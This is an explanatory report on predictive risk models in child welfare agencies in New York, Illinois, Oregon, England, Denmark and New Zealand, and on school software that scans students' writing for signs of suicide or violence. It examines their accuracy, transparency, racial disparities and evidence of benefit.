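ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the severe-harm model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that nothing her office receives from ACS in these cases suggests that such a tool exists. Several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of it from The Markup's reporters. Two of the 13 Black parents Washington interviewed knew that ACS used algorithms.

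ACS responded slowly to records requests and released little. After a request in December 2019, it took nine months to release three heavily redacted documents about its university contracts, according to Abdurahman. It withheld the algorithm itself, saying disclosure "could endanger the life or safety of any person". In May 2021, another request sought the models' inputs and accuracy studies. The correspondence published with Feathers's *Child welfare predictive analytics systems* (2021) shows that ACS extended its deadline eleven times, finally to December 29, 2022. It then released twelve documents and withheld others, citing privacy, trade secrets and an exemption for internal agency material. However, The Markup later obtained the technical audit through a records request.

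The city's annual disclosure describes the severe-harm model's inputs as administrative data on child welfare involvement, "including investigations" and time in foster care. A parent could read that entry without learning that the model had used her neighborhood, her mental health or abuse she suffered as a child.

As in Allegheny, there is good reason to keep individual scores from influencing investigators. That does not justify withholding the list of variables or the error rates, which would reveal nothing about any particular family. Hiding the scores is also less effective than it seems, because an investigator who knows how the unit chooses cases can infer from the review itself that the family scored high.

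### Whether the model only puts cases in order

ACS's main defense is that the model makes no decisions and only selects cases for employees to review. The agency gave this reason when the comptroller asked whether the public could complain about the model, answering that "there would be no basis for a complaint". Kroll, a firm that the state appointed to monitor ACS, had earlier praised the city's models in a 2017 report, which Abdurahman quotes. It said the models were intended for "enhanced services to high-need families" instead of removals, and so avoided difficult questions about false positives.

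The severe-harm model does not fit Kroll's description well. Reviewers look for gaps in the investigation and make sure the field office fills them. A senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" and direct investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. Kaufman says these can include interviews with relatives and other contacts, referrals to services, and consultations with clinical experts or the agency's family court lawyers. An extra interview could reveal an injury that the first visit missed, or clear a parent if the person interviewed knew the accusation was false.

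This affects the family as well as the order of files. The school learns from a call to a teacher that the parents are under investigation, and a consultation with the agency's lawyers may be a step toward court. Ordinary investigations are already frightening. One mother told Washington that caseworkers came late at night, hours after she had reported an assault by her baby's father, and had her undress the baby for inspection. The model did not cause that visit, but its scores help determine which families face more scrutiny of this kind.

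The review could also make the model's predictions come true. A more thorough investigation may find more abuse, and Samant, the ACLU lawyer, told VICE that the tool could pressure workers to substantiate a case. The new model's training data run to 2022, so they include more than four years in which the old model chose cases for review. If those reviews produced more findings, the new model may have learned to give similar families higher scores.

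ACS has not studied how the extra review affects a case, including whether it makes removal more likely. Kaufman said an experiment to test this was not feasible, and noted that few cases end in removal. Because reviews are limited to about 3,000, ACS could instead compare families just above and just below the cutoff, as researchers did with the color changes on another county's screen. It could track their later injuries, removals and new reports without denying any family a review it would otherwise have had.

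## Models that were withdrawn, blocked or failed their tests

While New York has been adding models, several other governments have dropped theirs or stopped them before launch, sometimes because of poor accuracy and sometimes for other reasons.

### Illinois and the 100% predictions

Illinois hired Eckerd Connects, a Florida nonprofit, to find the child abuse investigations most likely to end in death or serious injury. Its software, Rapid Safety Feedback, gave each child named in a hotline allegation a score from 1 to 100. The state's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) described the score as the child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years. The Chicago Tribune found from state data that the software gave more than 4,100 children a probability of 90% or more, and 369 of them, all under nine, a probability of 100% (quoted in Miller, 2017, *DCFS says it's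 scrapping predictive analytics program*).

These figures cannot have been real probabilities. If 4,100 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, Illinois should have expected about 3,700 such cases among them in two years. Kentucky, which has a little over a third of Illinois's population, reviews about 250 child deaths and near-deaths a year. At that rate, all of Illinois would have had about 1,400 in two years. "Serious injury" may cover more than near-deaths, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

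In its reply to the Tribune, Eckerd Connects said that the scores measured how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and did not predict that the child would die or be hurt. It called the wording on the DCFS portal "confusing" and said it had corrected it. A child's case can closely match those past cases even though the child is very unlikely to die or be badly hurt. Suppose that 100 of 150,000 children will be killed or badly hurt, and that a certain pattern of facts fits 90 of them and 3% of the rest. The pattern then fits about 4,590 children, of whom 90, or about 2%, will be killed or badly hurt.

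Eckerd also pointed out that the 4,100 alerts were less than 3% of the 150,000 or more cases it had analyzed over two years. That is about 2,000 alerts a year for a whole state, fewer than the 3,000 cases that New York's review unit handles, so a specialist team could have managed them. Eckerd says it recommended that experienced reviewers, not frontline caseworkers, use the scores, but the Tribune reported that caseworkers were "alarmed and overwhelmed".

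The missed cases did more damage to the program's reputation. Semaj Crosby, aged 17 months, did not have a high-risk score. Searchers found her dead under a couch in April 2017, after at least ten abuse investigations. The Chronicle of Social Change names another child under two, Itachi Boyle, who died without a high-risk rating after several investigations. Two deaths cannot establish a model's error rate, since any model will miss some cases. But a simple count of investigations would have flagged Semaj's family, so it is hard to see how a model with complete records could have failed to flag it.

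Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) attributes Illinois's poor data to entry errors, missing information and the erasure of reports that investigators had judged unfounded. Since unsubstantiated reports predict later ones almost as well as substantiated reports do, the state was deleting some of its most useful data. Eckerd blamed errors in the state's data for the results. That may be right, but the company could still have noticed that its software was rating hundreds of children at 100% risk.

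DCFS director Beverly Walker ended the program in December 2017, saying it "wasn't predicting any of the bad cases". According to the Associated Press (2017), the department planned to improve how it linked investigations and considered asking legislators to let it keep records of unproven allegations. Walker's predecessor, George Sheldon, had awarded the program's contract without competitive bids, and two state inspectors general had found mismanagement in how his department classified it.

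Samant and colleagues found that Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma had also dropped Eckerd's tool by 2021, although other states still used it. Illinois now relies on structured assessments by caseworkers. Illinois DCFS's *Safety Assessment and Family Evaluation (SAFE) Model* describes a move, over three to five years, from a 1990s safety protocol to a set of linked assessments that begins at intake and follows the parents' progress.

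### Oregon's attempt to equalize errors

Oregon modeled its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny's but used only child welfare records. According to a November 2019 report by the Oregon Department of Human Services, the software combined details of the current call with 18 months of the family's history, using more than 180 variables. For each child, it estimated the chance of removal within two years if the agency investigated, and the chance of a later investigation if the agency did not. The screener saw each estimate as a score from 1 to 4. The developers avoided a finer scale because they feared workers would apply their own cutoffs, for example by demanding a higher score for boys than for girls.

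The department tested the tool on past referrals involving 144,166 children. Of those with a removal score of 4, 55% entered foster care within two years, compared with 16% of those scoring 3, 3% of those scoring 2 and 1% of those scoring 1. Screeners working without the tool had sent 34% of the lowest-scoring children for investigation. They had also closed the referrals of a third of the highest-scoring children, 40% of whom later entered foster care. As in Allegheny, this suggests that the records held information screeners were not using.

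Oregon did more than Allegheny to try to equalize error rates across racial and ethnic groups. The department argued that leaving race out of a model does not achieve this, because other variables, such as the number of past reports, can stand in for race. It therefore set separate thresholds for each group when converting probabilities into scores. It chose thresholds that brought the groups' error rates closer together while keeping the model accurate and staying near the original cutoffs.

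To measure the result, the department took each pair of its four groups and divided the smaller false positive rate by the larger one. It did the same with the false negative rates. The smallest of the twelve ratios was the "error rate balance", with 1 meaning that all groups had identical error rates. The correction raised it from 0.43 to 0.76 for the removal model. The rates themselves changed as follows, counting scores of 3 and 4 as high:

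| Group | Wrongly scored high: before | After | Wrongly scored low: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| Native American | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| White and Asian | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

(The department labels the groups only with codes. The fourth, "WA", appears to combine white and Asian children.)

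Before the fairness correction, Native American children had by far the most false alarms, and Black children had the fewest. The correction therefore made false alarms more common for Black children and less common for Native American children. It also made the tool miss fewer Black children who were later removed. Both changes for Black children meant that more Black families came under suspicion.

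Part of the improvement came from flagging more children. The share with a removal score of 3 or 4 rose from about 21% to 24%, which raised the overall false positive rate. The department describes the drawback as a fall in accuracy from 81% to 79%, but only 7% of the children were removed, so a tool that flagged nobody would have been 93% accurate.

Equalizing error rates also worsens calibration. After the correction, a Native American child needed a higher estimated probability of removal than before to get a score of 3, while a Black child needed a lower one. The department measured errors by comparing scores with actual removals, so it could not use the correction to detect bias in the removals themselves.

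The tool went live with 11 screeners in December 2018. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief* says the state was merging its local hotlines at the same time and hiring about 70% of the new central hotline's staff from outside child welfare. By December 2019, the department expected screeners to send fewer low-risk and more high-risk cases for investigation, and expected fewer disproportionate placements of children of color. It warned that so many changes at once would make the effect of any one hard to identify.

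### Why Oregon dropped the tool

In May 2022, Oregon told its staff that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. The announcement came weeks after news reports on racial disparities in Allegheny's scores. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that an email to staff presented the change as a way to reduce disparities in investigations. But in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022), department spokesman Jake Sunderland said that biased results were not the reason. He said the score could not be combined with the state's new screening process, Structured Decision Making (SDM), because SDM uses "family specific information" and the score relied on aggregate data.

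This explanation is only partly convincing. The developers fitted the model to aggregate data, but it scored each family on that family's own records, and a screener could have considered the score together with the SDM form. But screeners use the form to check whether an allegation meets the legal definition of abuse, and a call that describes no abuse doesn't meet it, however high the score. An agency that applies such a test strictly therefore has less use for a score.

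The timing supports Sunderland's claim that the press did not cause the decision. Oregon had been working with the nonprofit Evident Change on SDM since 2020, well before the articles appeared. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, which supports predictive models, suggests that biased press coverage may be influencing governments and says that the Associated Press seemed eager to take credit for Oregon's withdrawal. Neither side has produced evidence that the tool made Oregon's investigations more equal or less equal. Ho and Burke report that a second Oregon model, meant to help decide when foster children could go home, had already been stopped for lack of adequate data.

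Oregon DHS's *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report 2024* says the SDM tool came into use in August 2022. It gives screeners definitions and examples, and guides them in deciding whether to investigate and how quickly. The department expects it to make decisions more consistent and reduce racial disparities. Staff and outside partners soon asked for changes, and the department planned to introduce a revised version in early 2026.

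In February 2026 the revision was only about 40% complete, according to Oregon DHS's *Progress Report to the Governor* (2026). Consistency was the first of the tool's stated goals, but Oregon had only just begun work on measuring whether different screeners reach the same decision, three and a half years after introducing the tool. Oregon sent 48.6% of reports for investigation in 2025, compared with 51% in 2018. A checklist is easier for a parent or caseworker to understand than a model with 180 variables, but it also needs testing. Oregon had published much more detail about the errors of the model it dropped than about those of the checklist.

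### England's test in four local authorities

Some local authorities in England, which run children's social care, began experimenting with predictive models in the 2010s. The London borough of Hackney bought a system from Xantura to identify families who might need early help. Hackney dropped the system in late 2019 because it had not brought the expected benefits, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*.

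What Works for Children's Social Care, a research center, then built and tested its own models with four local authorities. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the results, which first appeared in September 2020. Social workers in each area chose two outcomes to predict, such as whether a child whose case they had closed would return within a year and need a formal protection plan. The researchers used three to seven years of records and tried the models with and without the text of social workers' reports.

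Before starting, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision. To calculate it, they ranked the cases from highest score to lowest. At each child who really had the outcome, they noted the precision, which is the share of children up to that point in the list who had the outcome, and then they averaged these figures. Suppose two of ten children have the outcome and the model ranks them first and fourth. The precision is 1 out of 1 at the first child and 2 out of 4 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Unlike the AUC, this measure drops sharply when many children without the outcome rank near the top. A model that guesses at random gets an average precision of about the base rate, the share of all children who have the outcome, which was between 2% and 17% for the English outcomes.

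None of the 24 models passed. On average, they missed four out of five children who went on to have the outcome, and six out of ten children they flagged did not have it. If 50 out of 1,000 children had the outcome, a model with these error rates would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly, and miss 40. Ten of the models had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers dismissed this as an "easy win" because most children were not at risk and the models mainly identified those children correctly.

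Adding the text of social workers' reports improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, the center's director, told Community Care that he had not expected this, because his earlier study in one borough had found a clear benefit. He suggested that staff turnover and new ways of working change how people write reports, so patterns in old text may not hold in new text. More cases might have improved just over half of the models, but going further back in time to find them probably would not have helped.

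These results are a good reason for caution, partly because the researchers set their standard in advance and published a failure. But the pass mark was demanding. The figures for Oregon's removal score give an average precision of only about 0.25 if children with the same score count as tied. A finer scale would raise this somewhat, but Oregon's tool would very probably have failed the English test, even though 55% of the children it scored highest were later removed.

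The test also compared the models with a fixed number, not with social workers. If the base rate is 5% and a model is right for 40% of the children it flags, it does eight times better than chance. Such a model could be useful for choosing cases for a second look, provided nobody takes a low score as reassurance. The researchers' main worry was that low scores could reassure social workers and leave the children the models missed worse off than before.

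In a poll of 129 social workers for the study, only 26% supported the most popular use, finding families for early help, and 34% thought that social work should not use predictive models at all. An ethics review that the center had commissioned earlier, described in the University of Oxford's *New report on ethics of machine learning techniques in children’s social care*, noted that a growing number of local authorities were using such methods, some more openly than others.

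England did not ban the models after these findings. Sanders said it was now up to anyone claiming they worked to publish how well the models performed. The UK government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) advises local authorities on data quality, bias, testing, oversight and buying software. Independent evidence remains limited. Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026), in *Beware the algorithm*, searched 5,393 records for empirical research on predictive analytics in children's services and found 37 studies that met their criteria. They argue that agencies often adopt the models without enough scrutiny of their accuracy or social effects.

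### An audit of a Danish decision aid

Danish researchers developed a model to help caseworkers assess reports about children, at about the same stage of a case as Allegheny's tool. Moreau Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara audited it from outside in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024). They found that the model discriminated by age, gave inconsistent risk scores and had information leakage, which makes a model look more accurate in tests than it will be in use. They advised against using such algorithms in child protection.

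Age is a legitimate factor in judging danger, because a blow that bruises a teenager can kill a baby. But a model trained on past interventions can use age wrongly. If an agency places teenagers in care more often than toddlers, for instance because teenagers run away or clash with their parents, the model will learn to score teenagers higher and may rank a toddler below a teenager who is in less danger. Developers would not see this in an overall AUC, because age can help a model predict placements while making it worse at predicting harm. They can check for it by changing only the age in otherwise identical cases and by reporting accuracy separately for each age group.

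One of the main arguments for using a model is that it treats similar cases alike, whoever is on duty. Inconsistent scores take away that advantage, and a caseworker who sees only the number cannot tell when it has changed without good reason.

### Gladsaxe's plan to score every family

The decision aid scored a child only after someone had made a report. The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, near Copenhagen, wanted to find vulnerable children earlier by combining records it already held on families with children. According to a 2018 article in *Foreign Policy* by Jacob Mchangama and Hin-Yan Liu, its model gave 3,000 points for a parent's mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment. Divorce also added to the total.

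A points system is easier to explain than a regression with hundreds of variables, but this one produces strange totals. An unemployed parent who missed one doctor's appointment and one dentist's appointment would score 1,800 points, while a parent with a mental illness whose children were well looked after would score 3,000. Unemployment, missed appointments and mental illness are not acts of abuse, and some are reasons to seek help. Parents who learned that a diagnosis raised their score might well avoid seeing a psychiatrist.

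Danish data protection rules did not allow Gladsaxe municipality to combine the records in this way when nobody had raised a concern about the child. Gladsaxe asked the government for an exemption, and the government refused. Critics had objected to the surveillance of ordinary families, and the model never went into use. The refusal settled only whether Gladsaxe could lawfully use the data, not whether the points would have identified the right children.

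*Three roads to Rome* (2021), a study by Danish, British and New Zealand researchers, notes that governments adopt predictive tools both to target services better and to save money. These aims can conflict in a scheme like Gladsaxe's. Finding more families who need help saves money only if the help prevents something more expensive, such as foster care, and a municipality with no services to offer gains little from finding them.

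### New Zealand and the "lab rats"

New Zealand had considered a similar idea for newborns. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who later built Allegheny's tool, began working on a national model there about 2012. It used government data to predict whether the authorities would confirm that a child had been maltreated by age five. In 2015, officials proposed to score newborns and check whether the predictions came true, without acting on the scores. The social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study. "These are children, not lab rats," she said, according to the Associated Press.

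There was a scientific reason not to visit the highest-scoring families, since visits could have changed the outcomes that the study was meant to check. But under this design, officials would have had a list of babies they believed to be in danger and done nothing for them, which would have been very hard to defend if one of those babies had died.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by scoring children born years ago and checking what happened to them. The test leaves no baby without help, and the results are available immediately. It cannot show whether the live software works properly, as Allegheny discovered when its tool began to display wrong scores, but developers can check that separately by comparing live scores with recalculated ones over a few weeks.

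Emily Keddell, a social work professor at Otago University, concluded that the model would probably have flagged more Māori families for investigation and added to the stigma they already face. A better study design would not have answered this objection. Vaithianathan replied that she and her colleagues welcome such criticism and that she has worked extensively with Māori researchers. She thinks governments should listen to critics and then decide for themselves.

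The developers continued their work in the United States. In a conversation published by CELCIS, a Scottish center for children's care, Putnam-Hornstein said she had realized she could help get such tools to frontline workers instead of only writing papers about what the data could do.

### Hello Baby

Allegheny County began scoring newborns in 2020 under a program called Hello Baby, using a model separate from the hotline tool. According to Samant and colleagues, the model uses birth, child welfare, prison, court, housing and juvenile probation records to put each newborn in one of three tiers, based on how likely the child is to enter foster care before age three. A social worker and a "family engagement specialist" visit parents in the highest tier, ask what they need and offer services. The parents can refuse.

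The county acts on the scores, which would not have happened in New Zealand's study, but a high score leads to an offer of help instead of an investigation. A false positive is much less serious than at the hotline because a family that did not need help receives an unnecessary visit and perhaps some useful support.

Hello Baby is not fully separate from child protection, however. If parents accept help, its team may consult child welfare staff "based on the family's wishes". Visitors must also report any maltreatment they observe, and the county acknowledges in its FAQ that contact with service providers may make a report more likely. For example, a mother who accepts help with her drinking lets someone into her home who may have to report it to the hotline, and she may have had little contact with people with that duty before.

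### Arguments over scoring children nobody has reported

The best argument for scoring children at birth is that a hotline depends on someone noticing a problem. Babies cannot ask for help and often see no teacher or other professional regularly, so the harm may already be serious by the time a neighbor calls. Parents in the greatest difficulty may also be the least likely to seek services. A county that can afford intensive support for only a few hundred families needs some way to choose them, and the model's developers see a duty to use whatever information is available.

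Opponents object that the state has no reason to suspect these families of anything. A referral at least contains an allegation about a particular child, whereas a newborn's score is based entirely on facts about the parents, such as an old jail stay or a childhood in foster care. Parents gave much of this information to the government for other purposes. Even if the scores are first used to offer help, a later official could use them for investigations, since they would already exist. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that clients have asked her whether the county was watching them because they had used public assistance.

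Few newborns enter foster care, which also counts against scoring them. Suppose that 200 of a county's 10,000 newborns would enter foster care by age three, and the county visits the families of the 500 with the highest scores. If those 500 include 100 of the 200, one visit in five reaches a family whose child would enter care, and half of the children who would enter care get no visit.

If the support prevents a quarter of the removals among the families it reaches, 25 children who would have gone into care stay at home. If the visitors also report 5% of the other 400 families to the hotline, 20 families face a referral they might never have had. Most people would probably accept this trade-off if the visitors' reports were well founded and led to help, but not if they led to removals of children who were safe. Evaluators could not tell which had happened from the number of removals alone,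 so they would also need to track injuries and how many reports came from the visitors.

The county could avoid scoring by offering a visit to every family with a new baby. This would reach all 200 families without stigmatizing any, but it would take twenty times as many visits, and parents in serious difficulty would need much more than one. As a middle course, the county could offer every family a short visit and let the visitor and the parents decide together whether more help is needed. They would base the decision on what the parents say about their lives now, but this approach would again miss parents who do not trust the visitor enough to tell the truth.

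## How software that reads students' writing works and how often it is right

Like Hello Baby, school monitoring software covers children nobody has raised a concern about. But most products raise an alert about a single message or search instead of giving each child a score.

### One message's path through Gaggle

If a school uses Gaggle, one of the best-known products for reading students' writing, the software will scan what a student types to a friend in a shared Google document, even at eleven at night. A line such as "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" could be a cry for help, a song lyric or a joke about a math test.

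Gaggle says in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* that it covers email, documents, chats and calendar entries in school Google and Microsoft accounts, as well as Canvas, a platform for coursework. It also says that it covers web activity in the main browsers, but denies this in another answer on the same page. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, report that the scanning runs 24 hours a day and continues when students log in to a school account on their own devices. It can also reach a student's camera roll. Wake County Public School System (2021) warned students in North Carolina that they could be held accountable for pictures their phones upload to their school Google Drive.

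The software checks the text against a list of words and phrases. It also runs classifiers, models that learn from examples to sort text into categories such as self-harm or bullying. Districts can ask Gaggle to add local slang. If the software flags the student's line, a Gaggle employee reads it with the surrounding text and can discard it. If the line looks serious, a second employee decides what kind of problem it is and how urgent. Gaggle says its reviewers send alerts for less than 3% of what the software flags.

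Gaggle's response rubric has three tiers. The company emails the student a warning for a "violation" and sends administrators a copy after several warnings. It emails the school's chosen contacts about "questionable content" and phones them about a "possible student situation". The student's line on its own would probably lead to an email, because it refers to self-harm without showing an imminent threat. If she added that she had already hurt herself, Gaggle would call.

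The district decides who gets the call, for example a counselor, principal or superintendent. If nobody responds to three attempts and a child's life seems to be in immediate danger, Gaggle asks the local police to check on the child. The company says it treats about 0.0036% of items as incidents that an adult should know about, and calls the police in about 0.41% of those. It scans roughly 10 billion items a year, so those rates would mean 360,000 incidents and about 1,500 calls to the police, not counting calls that schools make to the police after an alert.

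The results depend heavily on the reviewers. Former moderators said they had too little time to judge how serious an item was, according to LA School Report. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that some people "are not fast decision-makers". Cai (2026), in *Beyond the Classroom*, repeats a criticism that reviewers are expected to review hundreds of incidents an hour. At 300 an hour, a reviewer would have 12 seconds to read each student's line and its context.

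### How the other products differ

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, compared the websites of 14 vendors in the first half of 2024. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock, and six said that they had staff who review automated alerts. Websites are an imperfect guide, and the study lists Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, which conflicts with Gaggle's own account and with news reports. For the five best-known vendors, the table combines the study with the companies' descriptions:

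| Vendor | Human review | Standing score for each student | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaggle | Yes, for every alert | None listed | Deletes or quarantines explicit images |
| GoGuardian | Optional, for the most urgent alerts (2021) | None listed | Separate products for web pages and for suicide risk |
| Lightspeed | Yes | None listed | Software installed on school devices |
| Bark | Yes | Yes | Basic service free to schools |
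| Securly | None listed | Yes | Urges students to reconsider harassing messages as they type |

GoGuardian's Admin software flags web pages that contain listed words, mainly to catch pornography and other unsuitable material. Beacon, which is sold separately, uses a classifier to find signs of suicide, self-harm or violence, and sorts them into categories such as "suicide research" and "active planning". In a product sheet, GoGuardian (2021) offers human review of active planning alerts as an extra. Beacon has also scanned what students write to AI chatbots since the summer of 2025, according to a September press release by GoGuardian (2025).

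Lightspeed Alert can detect words that a student types but never sends. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a Florida school where two students typed something threatening about a teacher and deleted it, but the software had already detected it.

Only four of the 14 vendors said that they give each student a "risk" or "wellness" score: Ativion, Bark, Linewize and Securly. An alert concerns one piece of writing, which a counselor can read to see what caused the alert. A score stays with the student, so a violent short story in October could affect how staff read a message in March. But it could also draw attention to a student whose messages are worrying only when read together. Staff sometimes keep an informal score themselves. In a Missouri district that uses Bark, a technology director said that some students "go up the priority list" whenever they trigger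 an alert, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

Nobody has an independent count of the students under such monitoring. A New York Times investigation described by Reason (2024) put the share at almost half of American schoolchildren. Bryan and Lurye report that Gaggle covers about 6 million students in 1,500 districts. GoGuardian claimed about 27 million students in 11,500 schools, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, but that figure includes schools that use the company's other products without Beacon. In 2021, Bark reported covering more than 5 million children in 2,600 districts.

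### How often the alerts are right

Vendors keep their error rates private, so the best figures come from districts that recorded what happened to their alerts. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's software produced more than 1,200 alerts in about ten months. According to Lurye's analysis of public records, school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework.

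Those 1,200 alerts had already passed Gaggle's human reviewers. If the reviewers discarded 97% of what the software flagged, as the company says they generally do, the software must have flagged about 40,000 items in Lawrence. Only about 1% of those would have led to an alert that officials took seriously. Human review therefore greatly reduces the number of alerts officials receive, but most of the alerts that pass it are still wrong.

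In Lawrence, Gaggle mistakenly flagged a student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also deleted photographs from a photography class as suspected nudity, and the students used backup copies to prove the mistake. Officials later changed the settings to reduce false alerts. They say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which is a substantial number for one district if they judged the threats correctly.

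Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises "Less Than 1% False Positives" without defining the term. If the company divides wrong alerts by all the harmless items it scans, almost any product could claim a rate below 1%. For example, 800 wrong alerts among 5 million harmless items would be a rate of 0.016%. Gaggle may also count an alert as correct when the text mentions suicide, even in an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. A counselor could not use either figure to work out how many of her alerts are worth acting on.

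Records from other districts show how many students the software flags, but not how often its alerts are right. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrollment, in the year to October 2024. Over 1,000 of the documents it flagged there concerned suicide, and almost 800 concerned threats of violence. Bryan and Lurye, who saw many of the documents after the district released them by accident, found serious cases as well as false alarms, such as an essay about sexual consent. At the district's arts school, Gaggle flagged about one in four students, which may mean that its students are more troubled, or only that they write more fiction.

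Products that send alerts straight from the software can produce far more of them. The Missouri district that uses Bark has about 400 students and has received hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022. Even 200,000 alerts would be 500 per student, more than any school could look into.

The largest outside study of GoGuardian is *GoGuardian*, a report for EFF by Maass, Barnett and Kelley. They requested records from 27 districts in 2022 and 2023, and ten supplied at least some. In Imperial, California, a district of about 4,400 students, the Admin software flagged 9,387 page visits in six days. More than 1,000 were searches for video games that the school's filter would not block, and 44 were visits to the website of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The software matched words anywhere in a page's code, including words students could not see. It flagged a National Archives page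 about the Constitution, for instance, because the page's code contained the titles of books about Nazi Germany and Bloody Sunday.

GoGuardian also offers "Smart Alerts", which appear when its algorithm is at least 50% confident that a page is explicit. If that confidence were calibrated, at least half the alerts would be right. But of the dozens of alerts EFF examined from one Texas district, only two seemed to involve explicit material, and a few more correctly pointed to self-harm. EFF campaigns against this kind of software and did not calculate an overall error rate, but its examples leave little doubt that most of the web flags were useless as warnings.

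These results do not apply to Beacon, which looked considerably better in EFF's small sample. A Florida district supplied a couple of dozen Beacon alerts, and most came from searches that plainly referred to suicide. The researchers concluded that people searching about suicide tend to use clear and specific words, which makes those searches easier to identify than pornography. Beacon still made mistakes, such as labeling a student as actively planning suicide after a crossword site suggested "noose" as a type of western necktie.

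The main peer-reviewed study of Bark, by researchers at the company and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports much higher accuracy. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) puts the accuracy of severe suicide alerts above 95% but doesn't explain how the company measured it. As in the earlier example of an invented school district, even with accuracy that high, it can happen that only a small share of alerts are correct when real cases are rare.

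Sumner and colleagues also compared 227 students who had a severe alert with 1,135 similar students at the same schools. The odds of a severe alert were about 79 times as high for students with at least five kinds of earlier alert, such as bullying, drugs and depression, as for students with none. This is the best argument for a standing score, because it suggests that several minor signs together mean more than any one of them. But Bark's software produced both the earlier alerts and the severe ones, and a student who writes a lot about private feelings on school accounts would tend to trigger both. Reviewers confirmed the severe alerts, but the study did not check them against recorded suicide attempts.

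### Danger that produces no alert

A district can follow up its alerts to find out what share of them were correct, but this won't show how many students in danger the software missed. About 400 of the Lawrence alerts were not dismissed. If there were 500 dangerous situations in the district during those ten months, Gaggle caught 80% of them, but if there were 4,000 it caught only 10%, and the alert log would be the same in either case.

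Some students in danger write nothing about it, and others write on their own phones and private accounts. A Vancouver counselor told Bryan and Lurye that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find ways around it once they know it has flagged them, so monitoring can become less sensitive over time. The human reviewers may also discard a real warning among the 97% of flags they reject, and the school would not be told about it.

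Researchers need information from outside the software to estimate how many cases it misses. They could link hospital records of self-harm to the alert log and count how many of the injured students had triggered an alert in the month before. A confidential survey would capture distress among students who never go to a hospital. Vendors could also give a random sample of discarded flags to outside clinicians to review.

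How often the software is right depends on what it is meant to find. In a 2019 national survey cited by Sumner and colleagues, 18.8% of high school students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide. Because this group is large, software that looks for anyone in it can be fairly precise, though it will probably miss most of them. Far fewer students will attempt suicide in a given week, so software that looks for them is likely to be less precise. Vendors usually don't make clear which group their figures refer to.

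### Whether the software prevents suicide or violence

Companies often report how many lives they say they have saved. Gaggle said it saved 1,408 students in the 2020–21 school year. A spokeswoman told Education Week (2021) that the figure came from districts' reports, or from flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. GoGuardian said in a September 2025 press release that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm", but according to the footnote, this is the number of at-risk students its alerts brought to schools' attention. Some of these students were probably in great danger, but a count of alerts does not measure how many students would have died without one, or how many alerts were mistaken.

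Individual cases are more persuasive. Tracy Clements, then a counselor in Neosho, Missouri, received an alert that a student had searched for a lethal dose of a medicine. She could not reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. The alert may have saved the student's life.

The Pitch reports that the Neosho district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and had none in the four years after. If the old rate had continued and the deaths were independent, the chance of four years without one would be about 1 in 3,000 (e⁻⁸). Something probably changed, but the software may not have been the cause. The district adopted Beacon during a run of unusually bad years and alongside a broad community effort, to which Clements gives much of the credit. GoGuardian also chose to publicize Neosho from among thousands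 of customers.

In 2023, the research organization RAND published a preliminary review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*. Bryan and Lurye quote its finding of only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the review, told them that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school lacks counselors to respond.

The most important newer evidence is a preprint from April 2025, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compares 65 counties where schools made sustained use of Beacon with 1,236 others. Suicide rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average youth rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained after adjustment for demographics and region. The preprint includes a caveat that it can support only limited conclusions about cause.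 GoGuardian (2025) presents the result with the words "We analyzed", which suggests that the company took part in the research.

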